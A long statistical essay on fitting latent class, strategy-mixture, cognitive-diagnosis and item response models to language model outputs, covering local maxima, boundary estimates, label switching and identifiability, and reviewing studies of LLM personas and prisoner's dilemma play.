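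The *poLCA manual example* shows how often estimation can miss the best solution in an ordinary problem. It fits three classes to four questions from the 1982 General Social Survey, a US opinion survey, from 500 random starts. Of these, 258 reached the best log-likelihood, −2754.545. Another 14 stopped at −2755.617, only 1.1 lower, but with classes of 78%, 15% and 7% of respondents instead of 62%, 17% and 21%. An analyst who ran the program once and got one of those 14 solutions would report very different class sizes, with no sign of a problem in the fit.

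In that example, ten starts would almost certainly find the best solution. When only one start in a hundred finds it, a 95% chance of success takes about 300 starts. The package's help page, R Documentation's *poLCA*, recommends running the program repeatedly because the problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. The check is whether the best log-likelihood recurs. If it turns up only once in hundreds of starts, there may well be a better one that no start has reached.

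A large sample doesn't guarantee that the best log-likelihood will recur across random starts. Song and Hong (2026), in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, fitted latent classes to a million persona descriptions written by a language model, with five yes/no indicators for each. They used 500 random starts and then 1,000. The best log-likelihood recurred nine times for four classes but appeared only once for five, so they treated the five-class solution as possibly unstable.

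### Estimates at 0 or 1, and near-empty classes

If every row with any weight in a class has a yes on an item, the class's estimated yes probability for that item is exactly 1. A row with a no on that item then has zero probability of belonging to the class, whatever its other answers. EM also can't move an estimate away from 0 or 1. If the yes probability is 0, for example, rows with a yes get no weight in the class, so the next estimate is 0 again. Starting values should therefore never be exactly 0 or 1.

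Many estimates for language models will be 0 or 1, because tuned models give some answers nearly every time. An estimate of 1 can still come from a lower true probability. A persona that says yes 94% of the time would give 50 yeses out of 50 about one time in twenty. Standard errors based on the curvature of the log-likelihood are also invalid when an estimate is 0 or 1.

The common remedy for estimates of exactly 0 or 1 is a prior on the answer probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution, which acts like adding a few invented answers to each class. For example, if all 50 answers are yes, adding half a yes and half a no lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.99. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) includes a latent class model with such a prior, using the same concentration parameter for every class and question.

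Song and Hong's indicators recorded whether a description mentioned viewing, sharing, gaming, reading or listening. Their two-class fit separated the records perfectly, and its smaller class held 41.5% of them, exactly the share that mentioned viewing. The fit almost certainly had boundary estimates for viewing, with a probability of 1 in one class and 0 in the other, so the classes simply reproduced an observed item. The four-class fit also had two boundary estimates, a viewing probability of 0 in the reading class and a listening probability of 1 in the listening class.

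A related failure is the near-empty class. If a class starts close to a few unusual rows, the algorithm assigns those rows mostly to that class. The class's profile then moves towards their exact answers, and its weight shrinks to their share of the table. The class improves the fit slightly but describes very few rows. Its signs are a tiny weight and a profile of zeros and ones. Many analysts set a minimum class size. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026), a study of people's views on AI, used a minimum of 5%.

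A minimum class size set as a percentage is a poor rule for conversations with a language model. In a sample of 50 conversations, 5% is two or three rows, too few to estimate any profile. In a sample of 20,000, a persona that appears 2% of the time has 400 rows and may be what the analyst hoped to find. Song and Hong kept their listening class, which was 2.1% of the sample, because it covered about 21,000 records and had a distinct profile. They rejected the five-class solution, whose smallest class was 0.8%, partly because its extra class only split an existing one by how often descriptions mentioned viewing.

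### Label switching

The names A and B are arbitrary. If the analyst in the worked example had started A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, the algorithm would have ended with the same two profiles but with the names swapped. With $K$ classes, every solution has $K!$ versions, all with the same log-likelihood. This is harmless for a single best fit, but the analyst has to match the classes before comparing runs. The code in the *poLCA manual example* matches them by sorting on their answers to one question.

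Swapping class names can ruin the results of a Bayesian fit. Bayesian software usually draws many plausible sets of weights and profiles, then averages them. If the sampler swaps the names partway through, the draws for "class A" mix both personas. In the worked example, if the sampler spent half its time under each naming, the averages would show two identical classes, each with a weight of 0.5 and a yes rate of 0.54, the midpoint of 0.91 and 0.17.

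One fix is to impose an order, for example by calling the class with the larger weight A, but this is unreliable when the weights are close. It is more reliable to relabel the draws afterwards so that each matches a reference solution as closely as possible. Some quantities do not depend on the class names, such as the probability that two given conversations belong to the same class.

### When different classes give the same table

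Even with unlimited data, a search that never gets stuck at a local maximum can fail to recover the true parameters if two different sets of weights and profiles give every row the same probability. The parameters are then not identifiable.

If we keep only two items of the four-question example, two different mixtures give every answer pattern the same probability. Two yeses, for instance, have probability 0.579 under classes A and B, and also under a mixture with weight 0.6 on a yes rate of 0.952 and weight 0.4 on a yes rate of 0.297. A third item separates the mixtures, since three yeses have probability 0.513 under the first and 0.528 under the second. By a rough calculation, about 140 conversations would be enough to tell them apart.

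With $J$ yes/no items, $2^J$ classes can reproduce any distribution of answers if each class always gives its own pattern, so the model is testable only if the number of classes is limited. Montúfar (2010) proved in *Mixture decompositions of exponential families using a decomposition of their sample spaces* that $2^{J-1}$ classes are always enough and sometimes necessary. For four items, eight classes are enough because each class can fix one of the eight possible patterns of answers to the first three items, and its probability of a yes on the fourth can match the proportion of yes answers among cases with that pattern.

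Eight classes are necessary, for example, when a model gives only rows with an even number of yeses, all equally often. A class with any randomness in its answers would sometimes produce a row with an odd number, so each of the eight even rows needs its own class. With ten items, the same pattern requires 512 classes.

Extra classes can also reproduce the distribution of a different kind of model. In a mixed-membership model, a respondent is partly one type and partly another, and may answer each item as either. In *Describing disability through individual-level mixture models for multivariate binary data* (2007), Erosheva, Fienberg and Joutard proved that such a model with $K$ types and $J$ items gives the same distribution as a latent class model with $K^J$ classes and some constraints on them. Each class is one sequence of types, such as "type 1 on the first item, type 2 on the next".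 With two types and four items, there would be 16 classes.

### Three classes and four items

A latent-class model can have fewer parameters than the table has free probabilities and still not be identifiable. Leo Goodman showed this in 1974 for three classes and four yes/no items, where the model has 14 parameters (two free weights and twelve yes probabilities) and the table has 15 free probabilities. As Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) explain in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, the 14 parameters produce only a 13-dimensional set of distributions, so the weights and yes probabilities can vary along a curve without changing any row's probability.

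The missing dimension can be explained by arranging the answer probabilities in a 4 × 4 grid, with the answer patterns of items 1 and 2 as rows and those of items 3 and 4 as columns. Each class contributes a grid whose rows are proportional to one another, so the sum of three classes has at most three linearly independent rows, and its determinant must be zero. Pairing item 1 with item 3 or item 4 instead gives two more grids whose determinants must be zero. If any two of the three determinants are zero, so is the third, so there are only two independent restrictions on the 15 free probabilities, which leaves 13 dimensions.

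Montúfar cites a proof that this is the only combination of classes and yes/no items where the dimension falls short of the count, but an analyst with the four-question battery would run into it just by testing for a third persona. Unlike with a local maximum, many random starts reach the same best log-likelihood, but their estimates disagree even after the analyst lines up the class labels.

### How many items are enough

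Allman and colleagues give a general condition. With $K$ classes and $J$ yes/no items, the weights and profiles are generically identifiable, apart from the class names, if

$$J \ge 2\lceil \log_2 K \rceil + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof sorts the items into three bundles and treats each bundle as one item with many possible answers. A theorem by Joseph Kruskal covers the case of three items. For typical parameters it guarantees a unique solution if the three contributions add up to at least $2K + 2$, where each bundle contributes $K$ or its number of possible answers, whichever is smaller. A bundle of $\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ yes/no items has at least $K$ patterns and contributes $K$. Two such bundles and one single item, which contributes 2, reach exactly $2K + 2$.

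For four classes and five items, bundles of two, two and one give the required 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. For three classes and four items, the best split gives 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, one short of the 8 needed. Fewer items are needed when each has more options, because with $\kappa$ options the logarithm is to base $\kappa$. Three items with five options each are enough for up to five classes.

"Generic" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would miss them with probability 1. The exceptions still matter because a language model's personas are not random draws. If two classes have the same profile, the data determine only the sum of their weights. If two classes differ on only two items of a long battery, the other items carry no information about which of the two a run belongs to, and the problem reduces to the two-item example, which has more than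 one solution. Personas within one tuned model may well agree on most items, particularly those it answers the same way in every run. Only items on which the classes differ should count towards $J$, and the analyst doesn't know in advance how many there are. Allman and colleagues also assume that $K$ is known, and choosing it is a separate problem.

Gordon, Jahn and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions*, describe conditions under which a mixture of $K$ classes is always identifiable. There must be at least $2K - 1$ items, and every pair of classes must differ on each of them by at least some gap $\zeta$. With fewer items, some mixtures that meet the gap requirement produce the same distribution of answers as a different mixture.

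| Classes | Items needed so that parameters don't outnumber free probabilities | Items for the generic guarantee | Items, all separating every pair of classes, for the full guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| 16 | 7 | 9 | 31 |

Song and Hong's five indicators are just enough to guarantee generic identifiability with four classes. With five classes, the guarantee requires seven indicators. Song and Hong called their five-class model "close to saturated" because it has 29 parameters for 31 free probabilities.

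The number of rows is the other constraint. Gordon and colleagues prove that the worst-case sample size grows like $1/\zeta$ raised to a power proportional to $K$, where $\zeta$ is the smallest gap between classes. If $\zeta$ is 0.1, each added class multiplies the worst-case sample by the same power of ten. So a battery may be long enough for eight personas in principle and still need more conversations than anyone could run. Gordon and colleagues also distinguish identifying a mixture from learning it, which requires only a model that reproduces the observed patterns. An excellent fit shows the analyst has learned the distribution, but the true personas could still be quite different from the fitted ones.

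### What researchers have fitted so far

In an unrestricted latent class model, the data alone determine all the weights and profiles. A small number of preprint and web searches, as of October 2026, found no study that fits such a model to a single language model's repeated answers to a question battery without persona prompts. So few searches could easily miss a paper, but the gap seems real, which is surprising because the data are easy to collect. The searches mostly found latent class studies of people, such as *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025), which used poLCA to sort people who learn with language models into four types.

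*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) fits mixture models to 2,150 answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", 50 from each of 43 models, after converting each answer to a vector. The paper disputes an earlier finding that such answers fall into two clusters, since every clustering method it compares selects more than two. In a separate set of 750 answers, one image dominated and many rarer ones formed a long tail. Repeated sampling suits latent-class analysis, but each row here is one answer to one prompt, and the models are pooled. The clusters are therefore groups of similar answers, and the data can't show whether conversations that produce different metaphors also differ in their answers to other questions.

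*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) clusters the answers of prompted personas to many survey questions and compares the groups with those among the real respondents they imitate. The persona answers varied less than the human ones, with variance ratios below 0.7, and how well the groups matched depended heavily on the topic. The groups are not evidence about what a model does without persona prompts, because the prompts created the personas. The same limit applies to *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025), which models a population as a weighted mixture of prompted personas and so fixes the components in advance.

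Song and Hong's model is the closest published example, because it is a true latent class model with free weights and profiles, applied to text from a language model. Each row is a persona description from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas-Korea, and the indicators come from a dictionary search of the text. They found four classes, centred on viewing (20.8%), reading (3.8%) and listening (2.1%), plus a large low-mention class whose descriptions mentioned little (73.3%). The language model had written each description to match a given age, sex, occupation and region, so much of the variation between rows came from those inputs. Each additional ten years of age multiplied the odds of the viewing class, relative to the low-mention class, by 0.15. Without those inputs the classes might look entirely different. Song and Hong also caution that finding these classes doesn't guarantee that discrete groups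 exist.

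## Mixtures whose components are specified in advance

An analyst who already has a list of candidate types can fix their profiles and estimate only their weights. For a latent class model with five classes and ten yes/no items, this reduces the number of free parameters from 54 to four, because the other 50 are answer probabilities.

Fixing the profiles also makes estimation easier. The log-likelihood is then a concave function of the weights, so every local maximum is a global maximum, and the EM algorithm reaches the highest likelihood from any start that gives every class some weight. Labels cannot switch because each class keeps its own profile, and the analyst knows what each class means before collecting any data.

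The drawback is that the weights can be misleading if the list is wrong. If the list contains A and B from the four-question example, a yes rate of 0.69 on a single question gives A a weight of (0.69 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.7. Any yes rate between 0.2 and 0.9 gives A a weight between 0 and 1, whether or not A and B exist, so testing the list still requires answers to several questions from the same conversation.

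### Strategies in a repeated game

Experimental economists use this approach to find out how people play repeated games. Their usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the repeated version, players see what happened in earlier rounds, and a strategy is a rule for making the next choice based on that history.

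The Strategy Frequency Estimation Method, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011, treats a player's choices as a row and a list of strategies as the components. The list might contain:

- always cooperate
- always defect
- tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last choice
- grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good

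In a survey battery, the effect of earlier answers on later ones is a nuisance. Here each strategy specifies what that effect should be.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, write the model as follows. Player $i$ uses strategy $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. In each round the player follows the strategy with probability $1-\gamma$ and does the opposite with probability $\gamma$, the error rate. If strategy $k$ correctly predicts $M_{ik}$ of the player's $T_i$ choices, the likelihood of those choices under $k$ is

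$$P_i(k) = (1-\gamma)^{M_{ik}} \, \gamma^{\,T_i - M_{ik}}$$

The estimates are the values of $\gamma$ and the weights $\pi_k$ that maximise $\sum_i \log \sum_k \pi_k P_i(k)$, with the weights non-negative and summing to one.

Suppose the other player cooperates in every round of a five-round game except the second, and the player we are studying cooperates in every round except the third. With an error rate of 0.1 and equal weights on four strategies, the calculation gives:

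| Strategy | Predicted choices (C or D) | Correct out of 5 | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | C C D C C | 5 | 0.590 | 0.890 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 4 | 0.066 | 0.099 |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D | 3 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Most of the evidence comes from the rounds after the defection. If both players had cooperated throughout, the first three strategies would all have a likelihood of 0.590, and the game would give no evidence about which of them the player was using.

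### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) applied the method to Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-3.5, without persona prompts and at a temperature of 0.7. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability α, which ranged from 0 to 1. The prompt showed only the ten most recent rounds because, with the full history, Llama 2 first learned to defect against an opponent that always defected, then drifted back to full cooperation after about 50 rounds.

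The list had eight strategies, including the four above and some that choose at random. Grim trigger described Llama 3 best at every value of α. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 matched grim trigger against hostile opponents and the "always cooperate" strategy once α passed about 0.6. No other strategy on the list fitted well.

Fontana and colleagues contrast the models' grim trigger strategy with people's tendency to always defect in hostile conditions. When α is 0.5, the opponent first defects in round two on average, and after that both strategies defect in every round. They differ in only about two rounds out of 100, so the finding is essentially that the models start by cooperating.

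The paper also says that because this is a mixture approach, the scores for the different strategies need not add up to one. This is puzzling, because in a mixture every row comes from exactly one component, so they must. Scoring each game separately and then averaging, as the paper describes, doesn't explain it either. For a single game, $\sum_k \pi_k P(k)$ is a weighted average of the likelihoods, so it is highest when the best-matching strategy gets all the weight. Averaging over games then gives the share of games that each strategy matches best, and these shares add up to one unless tied strategies each count in full.

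The statement makes sense if a score measures how well one strategy matches the choices on its own, and Fontana and colleagues describe the scores as similarities. A score of 0.8 for grim trigger would then not mean that the model played grim trigger in 80% of games. Their results are good evidence of which listed rule the models' play most resembles, but not of whether a model switches between rules from game to game.

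Anwar and Georgalos use the standard constraint. In their experiment, 234 people played seven repeated games each, either against GPT-5.2 or against another person, and every round had an 80% chance of leading to another. Some participants could not chat with GPT-5.2, some chatted once before each game, and some chatted before every round. These are the estimated weights for GPT-5.2's own play:

| Strategy | No chat | One chat per game | Chat every round |
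|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 0.903 | 0.473 | 0.642 |
| Grim trigger | 0.075 | 0.429 | 0.000 |
| Always cooperate | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.233 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Two-round punishment | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.000 |
| Always defect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Error rate | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.034 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats the last choice if it earned one of the two higher payoffs and otherwise changes it. Each column of weights adds up to one, apart from rounding.

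Without chat, GPT-5.2 looks like a single type. The weight of 0.075 on grim trigger has a standard error of 0.058, so GPT-5.2 may play only tit for tat, with a 3% error rate. With one chat per game, it looks like a mixture of two types with similar weights, but Anwar and Georgalos attribute the change to the games it faced rather than to a change in the model. The cooperative strategies can be told apart only in rounds that follow a defection, which made up 46.5% of rounds without chat and about 16% with it.

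I don't think the histories are necessarily the whole explanation, though. Grim trigger appeared in 10.4% of the statements that people and GPT-5.2 made before a game, compared with 0.9% of those they made when they could chat every round. Speakers who stated it before a game followed it in 91.6% of rounds. A conversation may therefore have determined which rule GPT-5.2 would follow, much as a long prefix can determine a persona.

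The likelihood treats all of one subject's choices as a single row, which suits a person who uses the same strategy in all seven games. But GPT-5.2 started each game with no memory of the others, so if it draws a strategy at all, it draws one separately for each game. Treating its seven games against one participant as a single row would assign one strategy to seven separate conversations and could hide a real mixture.

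### Classes defined by skills

Cognitive diagnosis models, which come from educational testing, fix the structure of the classes and leave some of the probabilities to be estimated. Each class is a set of mastered skills, so $K$ skills give $2^K$ classes. A table called the Q-matrix records which skills each question requires, with $q_{jk} = 1$ if question $j$ requires skill $k$.

In the DINA model ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"), a respondent needs every required skill. Let $\alpha_{ik}$ be 1 if respondent $i$ has mastered skill $k$ and 0 otherwise. Then $\eta_{ij} = \prod_k \alpha_{ik}^{q_{jk}}$ is 1 only if the respondent has all the skills that question $j$ requires, and the probability of a correct answer is

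$$P(X_{ij}=1) = c_j^{\,\eta_{ij}} \, g_j^{\,1-\eta_{ij}}$$

The guess parameter $g_j$ is the chance of a correct answer without all the required skills, and the slip parameter $1-c_j$ is the chance of a wrong answer with them. If the two skills are algebra and geometry, there are four classes. On a question that requires both, the class with both skills succeeds with probability $c_j$ and the other three with probability $g_j$. For ten questions, an unrestricted four-class model has 43 parameters and the DINA model has 23.

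Two studies from 2026 use language models as the respondents. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 2,765 models to 903 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They grouped the questions by text similarity into 28 clusters and treated each cluster as a provisional skill. The algorithm could change the Q-matrix where it did not fit the answers.

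With 28 skills there are 268 million classes, too many to sum over, so Liu and colleagues estimate each model's set of skills directly and do not estimate class weights. Average mastery of the 28 skills had a rank correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy, so the overall ranking of models hardly changes. The new information is in the mastery of individual skills. DeepSeek models, for instance, had an average mastery of 0.58 on common divisors or multiples and 0.20 on vector operations.

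I would be careful with the word "mastery" here. The average guess parameter was 0.15, and the average of the other parameter was 0.53. By the paper's formula, 0.53 is the chance that a model with all the required skills answers correctly. The discussion of results calls it the slip rate, which fits better with its correlation of −0.88 with accuracy on each question. On that reading, the chance of success is 0.47. Either way, a model that has supposedly mastered everything a question requires gets it wrong about half the time. The slip parameter also reflects something else that affects the answers, perhaps the difficulty of the individual question or a skill that isn't on the list.

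In the same paper's simulation with 30 skills, 1,000 questions, a guess rate of 0.3 and a slip rate of 0.3, the method recovered 98% of individual skill entries but the complete profile of only about 61% of respondents. The gap between success rates with and without the required skills was 0.4 in that simulation and is no larger in the real data. So even if the DINA model were correct, a good share of the 2,765 profiles would probably contain a mistake.

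*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills that each question needs, and clustering reduced 13,276 different descriptions to 100 skills. Three annotators with engineering degrees checked 780 sampled matches between skills and questions and accepted 83.6% by majority vote. Mastery is a number between 0 and 1 that feeds a small neural network, so the method is a continuous relative of the latent class model.

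Fixing the Q-matrix in advance gives each dimension the same meaning in every training run, but the model misses some of the patterns in the answers. When Arda and colleagues retrained their model from different random starts, the skill estimates correlated at 0.96 between runs. A rival method gives each language model a vector of abilities with no fixed meaning. Its estimates had a correlation of about zero between runs, which rose to between 0.10 and 0.43 after the best rotation. However, the rival predicted better on questions not used to fit either one, scoring about 75 against 72 on a scale where 50 is chance.

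In both studies, each row represents a whole model. The same tools would apply to repeated runs of one model if each row were a conversation in which the model answered several questions.

### Prompted personas with learned weights

*Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* fixes the components by writing them as prompts. If $g_k$ is the description of persona $k$ and $x$ is the task, such as a film to review, the probability of a text $y$ is

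$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \, p_{LM}(y \mid g_k, x)$$

where $p_{LM}$ is the language model's own distribution. The full method adds a second layer. Along with the persona, it puts one real human example $(x_j, y_j)$ into the prompt, chosen with probability $\Omega_{kj}(x)$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k(x) \sum_{j} \Omega_{kj}(x) \, p_{LM}^{\tau_k}(y \mid g_k, x_j, y_j, x)$$

Each persona has its own temperature $\tau_k$, which the method also learns.

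The method turns the task, the personas and the examples into vectors, and gives more weight to personas whose vectors are close to the task's. Training adjusts the maps that produce these vectors to maximize the probability of the human texts, while the language model stays unchanged. Because 100 personas and 1,000 examples make 100,000 combinations, training scores only the four with the highest weights for each text. It also leaves each text out of its own list of examples, since otherwise the model could predict the text by copying it.

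The human data were news articles, restaurant reviews and two sets of film reviews, not survey answers. To create the personas, an algorithm sorted these texts into 100 clusters, and a language model wrote a description of each cluster. The method used Llama-3-8B to generate 5,000 texts for each dataset. The distance between the generated and human texts, measured after converting them to vectors, was on average 58.8% smaller than for the best competing method.

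Most of the improvement came from the human examples rather than the personas. On the news articles, the distance (lower is better) was 0.951 for the full method, 3.535 for plain prompting, and 3.694 for the method without human examples, so a weighted mixture of personas alone was no better than using no personas. Replacing the full method's personas with 100 that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the data gave 1.674, which is still far better than plain prompting.

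This differs from a latent class model in two ways. First, the model isn't small even though its components are fixed, because the learned maps hold roughly 295,000 numbers, calculated from their dimensions. Second, the weights depend on the task, and the model draws a new persona for every text. To simulate respondents to a battery of questions, an analyst would have to draw one persona per respondent and keep it for all of that respondent's answers. Otherwise, the answers would be no better than those from separate calls.

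### One type that errs or randomises

The natural rival to a list of types is a single type whose choices are noisy. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, build such a model for three games about shared resources. One set of preferences covers the player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. Given those preferences, the probability of choosing action $a$ in situation $s$ is

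$$P(a \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\, p_{\text{full}}(a \mid s) + \omega\, p_{\text{one}}(a \mid s)\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal{A}(s)|}$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ is the probability of an action when planning to the end of the game, $p_{\text{one}}$ is its probability when planning only one round ahead, and $\omega$ is the probability of the one-round mode. The lapse rate $\epsilon$ is the probability of choosing at random from the available actions. In both modes, better actions are more likely but the best is not always chosen, and there is a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action.

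This formula is also a mixture, but it draws a new component at every decision, whereas the strategy method draws one for the whole row. The noise is therefore independent from round to round, apart from the tendency to repeat. If a single type always intends to say yes but lapses with probability ε, it says yes with probability 1 − ε/2. A yes rate of 0.69 then requires a lapse rate of 0.62, and four yeses have probability 0.227, the same as for any single persona that answers independently at that rate. An analyst who fits only this model to a real mixture of A and B would wrongly conclude that the answers came from one respondent who lapses often.

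Abels and colleagues fitted the model to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, mostly with prompted priorities. Allowing for imperfect decisions improved predictions of held-out choices, and a model fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. This is reasonable evidence of stable preferences behind noisy choices. The same data could support a separate test of whether several types would predict better, since 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game were run ten times.

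A single type might also randomise on purpose, which is sometimes the recommended strategy in game theory. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this on six models with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. In his version, the matcher should pick each option half the time in equilibrium, even if the prize for matching on one of them is raised. With the highest prize, all six models picked that option in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned first, and people behave in much the same way.

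When the prizes gave no reason to prefer either option, the models chose each one half the time overall. They almost always picked the option listed first rather than choosing at random, and Foster had listed each option first equally often. Gemma 4 picked the first option in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so almost every time.

When the order of the options is randomised separately for each question, as advised, a model that always picks the first option looks like a persona with no opinion that picks uniformly at random. The analyst has to record the order of the options in each question to tell the two apart.

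In a separate task, Foster told the models to choose an option with a stated probability. None did so reliably without a tool, though access to a random number generator helped a great deal. Deliberate randomisation is therefore unlikely to explain a split in the answers of a model without such a tool. Sampling noise and layout effects could still lead one type to give two answers.

### When the true type is missing from the list

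Fitting a mixture with a fixed list of personas always produces weights, even if the true persona isn't on the list. Suppose a single persona answers yes to each of the four questions in the running example with probability 0.69, and the analyst's list contains only A and B. With plenty of data, the best-fitting weights are 0.76 for A and 0.24 for B, so the analyst wrongly infers that there are two personas. If instead the true classes are A and B, but the list contains A and a persona that answers at random, the best fit gives A a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.70, and the random persona takes the place of B, which usually says no.

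| Yes answers out of four | One persona: true share | One persona: fit with A and B | A and B: true share | A and B: fit with A and a random persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.502 | 0.460 | 0.403 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 0.229 | 0.212 | 0.274 |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.073 | 0.080 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.027 |

The problem is visible in the shares of answer patterns but not in the weights. In the second case, the fit predicts that about 3% of conversations will contain four "no" answers, but 12% do. An analyst who compares predicted and observed patterns would notice this with a fairly small sample.

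In repeated games, a player can seem to change strategy when its actual strategy is missing from the specified list. For example, a player might defect whenever its opponent defected in at least four of the last ten rounds. Against opponents that cooperate at random with probability α, it would cooperate in 5% of rounds at α = 0.4, 38% at 0.6, 65% at 0.7 and 88% at 0.8, passing 50% just below 0.65. Llama 2's cooperation was close to zero up to an α of 0.4 and rose fastest between 0.6 and 0.7. One rule that isn't on the list could therefore explain much of what looks like a switch from grim trigger to always cooperate. I chose this rule for illustration and have not fitted it to the data, but it is simpler than supposing that the model changes strategy with its opponent.

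A longer list of strategies only partly solves the problem, because choices in short games are not enough to distinguish many strategies. Anwar and Georgalos therefore used six, where an earlier study of human players had used 24. A high error rate can indicate that the list is missing a strategy, since choices that no listed strategy predicts count as errors. Anwar and Georgalos estimated an error rate of 0.165 for people playing without chat and 0.030 for GPT-5.2 in the same games, so the six strategies describe GPT-5.2 much better than they describe people.

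An analyst can also keep the listed profiles fixed and add one class whose profile the data determine. In the second example above, the free class would match B's yes rate of 0.2, and A's weight would return to 0.70. The extra class adds one parameter per yes/no item plus one for its weight, and it can reintroduce the local maxima. It is also unlabeled, so the analyst has to work out from its profile what kind of respondent it represents.

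## Continuous traits and blended types as rivals to classes

A latent class model gives every row one of a few fixed profiles. Item response models, which psychologists developed for tests and attitude scales, instead place each respondent on a continuous scale, the latent trait, and the probability of each answer depends on that position. If the runs of a language model differ only by degrees, an item response model can describe them without implying that there are distinct personas. The two kinds of model overlap, and in some cases they are the same model.

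### Three item response models

In the Rasch model, the simplest of the family, a respondent with trait $\theta_i$ says yes to item $j$ with probability

$$P(x_{ij} = \text{yes}) = \frac{e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}}{1 + e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}}$$

The log-odds of a yes are therefore $\theta_i - \delta_j$. The difficulty $\delta_j$ is the trait value at which yes and no are equally likely. Adding the same number to every trait and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the zero point, for example by making the difficulties average zero.

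The two-parameter model gives each item its own slope, or discrimination, $a_j$. The log-odds become $a_j(\theta_i - \delta_j)$, or equivalently $a_j\theta_i + d_j$. The steeper the slope, the more sharply the item separates respondents with different values of $\theta_i$. If the slope is near zero, all respondents have about the same probability of giving a particular answer.

The graded response model handles ordered options, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (4). Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, explains it as several yes/no models that hold at once. For each option $r$ above the lowest, the event "this option or a higher one" follows a Rasch model with the same trait and its own threshold:

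$$P(x_{ij} \ge r) = \frac{e^{\theta_i - \delta_{jr}}}{1 + e^{\theta_i - \delta_{jr}}}$$

The thresholds have to rise with $r$, because the probability of choosing 3 or higher can't exceed the probability of choosing 2 or higher. Suppose the four thresholds of a five-point item are −3, −1, 1 and 3. A respondent with a trait value of 0 chooses the middle option with probability 0.46 and each end option with probability 0.05. At a trait value of 2, the second-highest option is the most likely, with probability 0.46, and the top option has probability 0.27.

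All three models keep local independence, with the trait in the place of the class.

### Two classes are two points on a trait

In the four-question example, the log-odds of a yes are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for class A and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for class B. If every difficulty is zero, a Rasch model in which the trait equals 2.20 in 70% of rows and −1.39 in the other 30% is the latent class model in different notation, and it gives the same 16 row probabilities.

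The same is true of every two-class model if the items may have different slopes. Let $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ be the log-odds of a yes to item $j$ in classes A and B. Put B at a trait value of 0 and A at 1, and set $d_j = \beta_j$ and $a_j = \alpha_j - \beta_j$. The two-parameter formula $a_j\theta + d_j$ then gives $\beta_j$ for B and $\alpha_j$ for A. Both models have $2J + 1$ parameters. If A says yes to an item less often than B, the item has a negative slope. The equivalence fails only for probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite.

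Every slope in the example is 3.58, so the Rasch model is enough there. The model requires the gap in log-odds between the classes to be the same on every item.

A two-class model that fits well is not evidence against a single trait. The "two personas" and "one graded tendency" accounts differ on whether the rows sit at two values of the trait or spread across the range between them.

### What a third class adds

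Two classes can always be treated as two positions on one trait, but three classes usually can't, because the middle class would have to lie, in log-odds, the same fraction of the way between the outer two on every item.

Suppose two classes say yes to item 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and to item 2 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. A third class that says yes to item 1 with probability 0.6 is halfway between them on the log-odds scale. If the classes differ only on a single trait with a linear effect on the log-odds, the third class should also be halfway on item 2, at 0.67. If it says yes to item 2 with probability 0.95 instead, no such trait can produce all three profiles.

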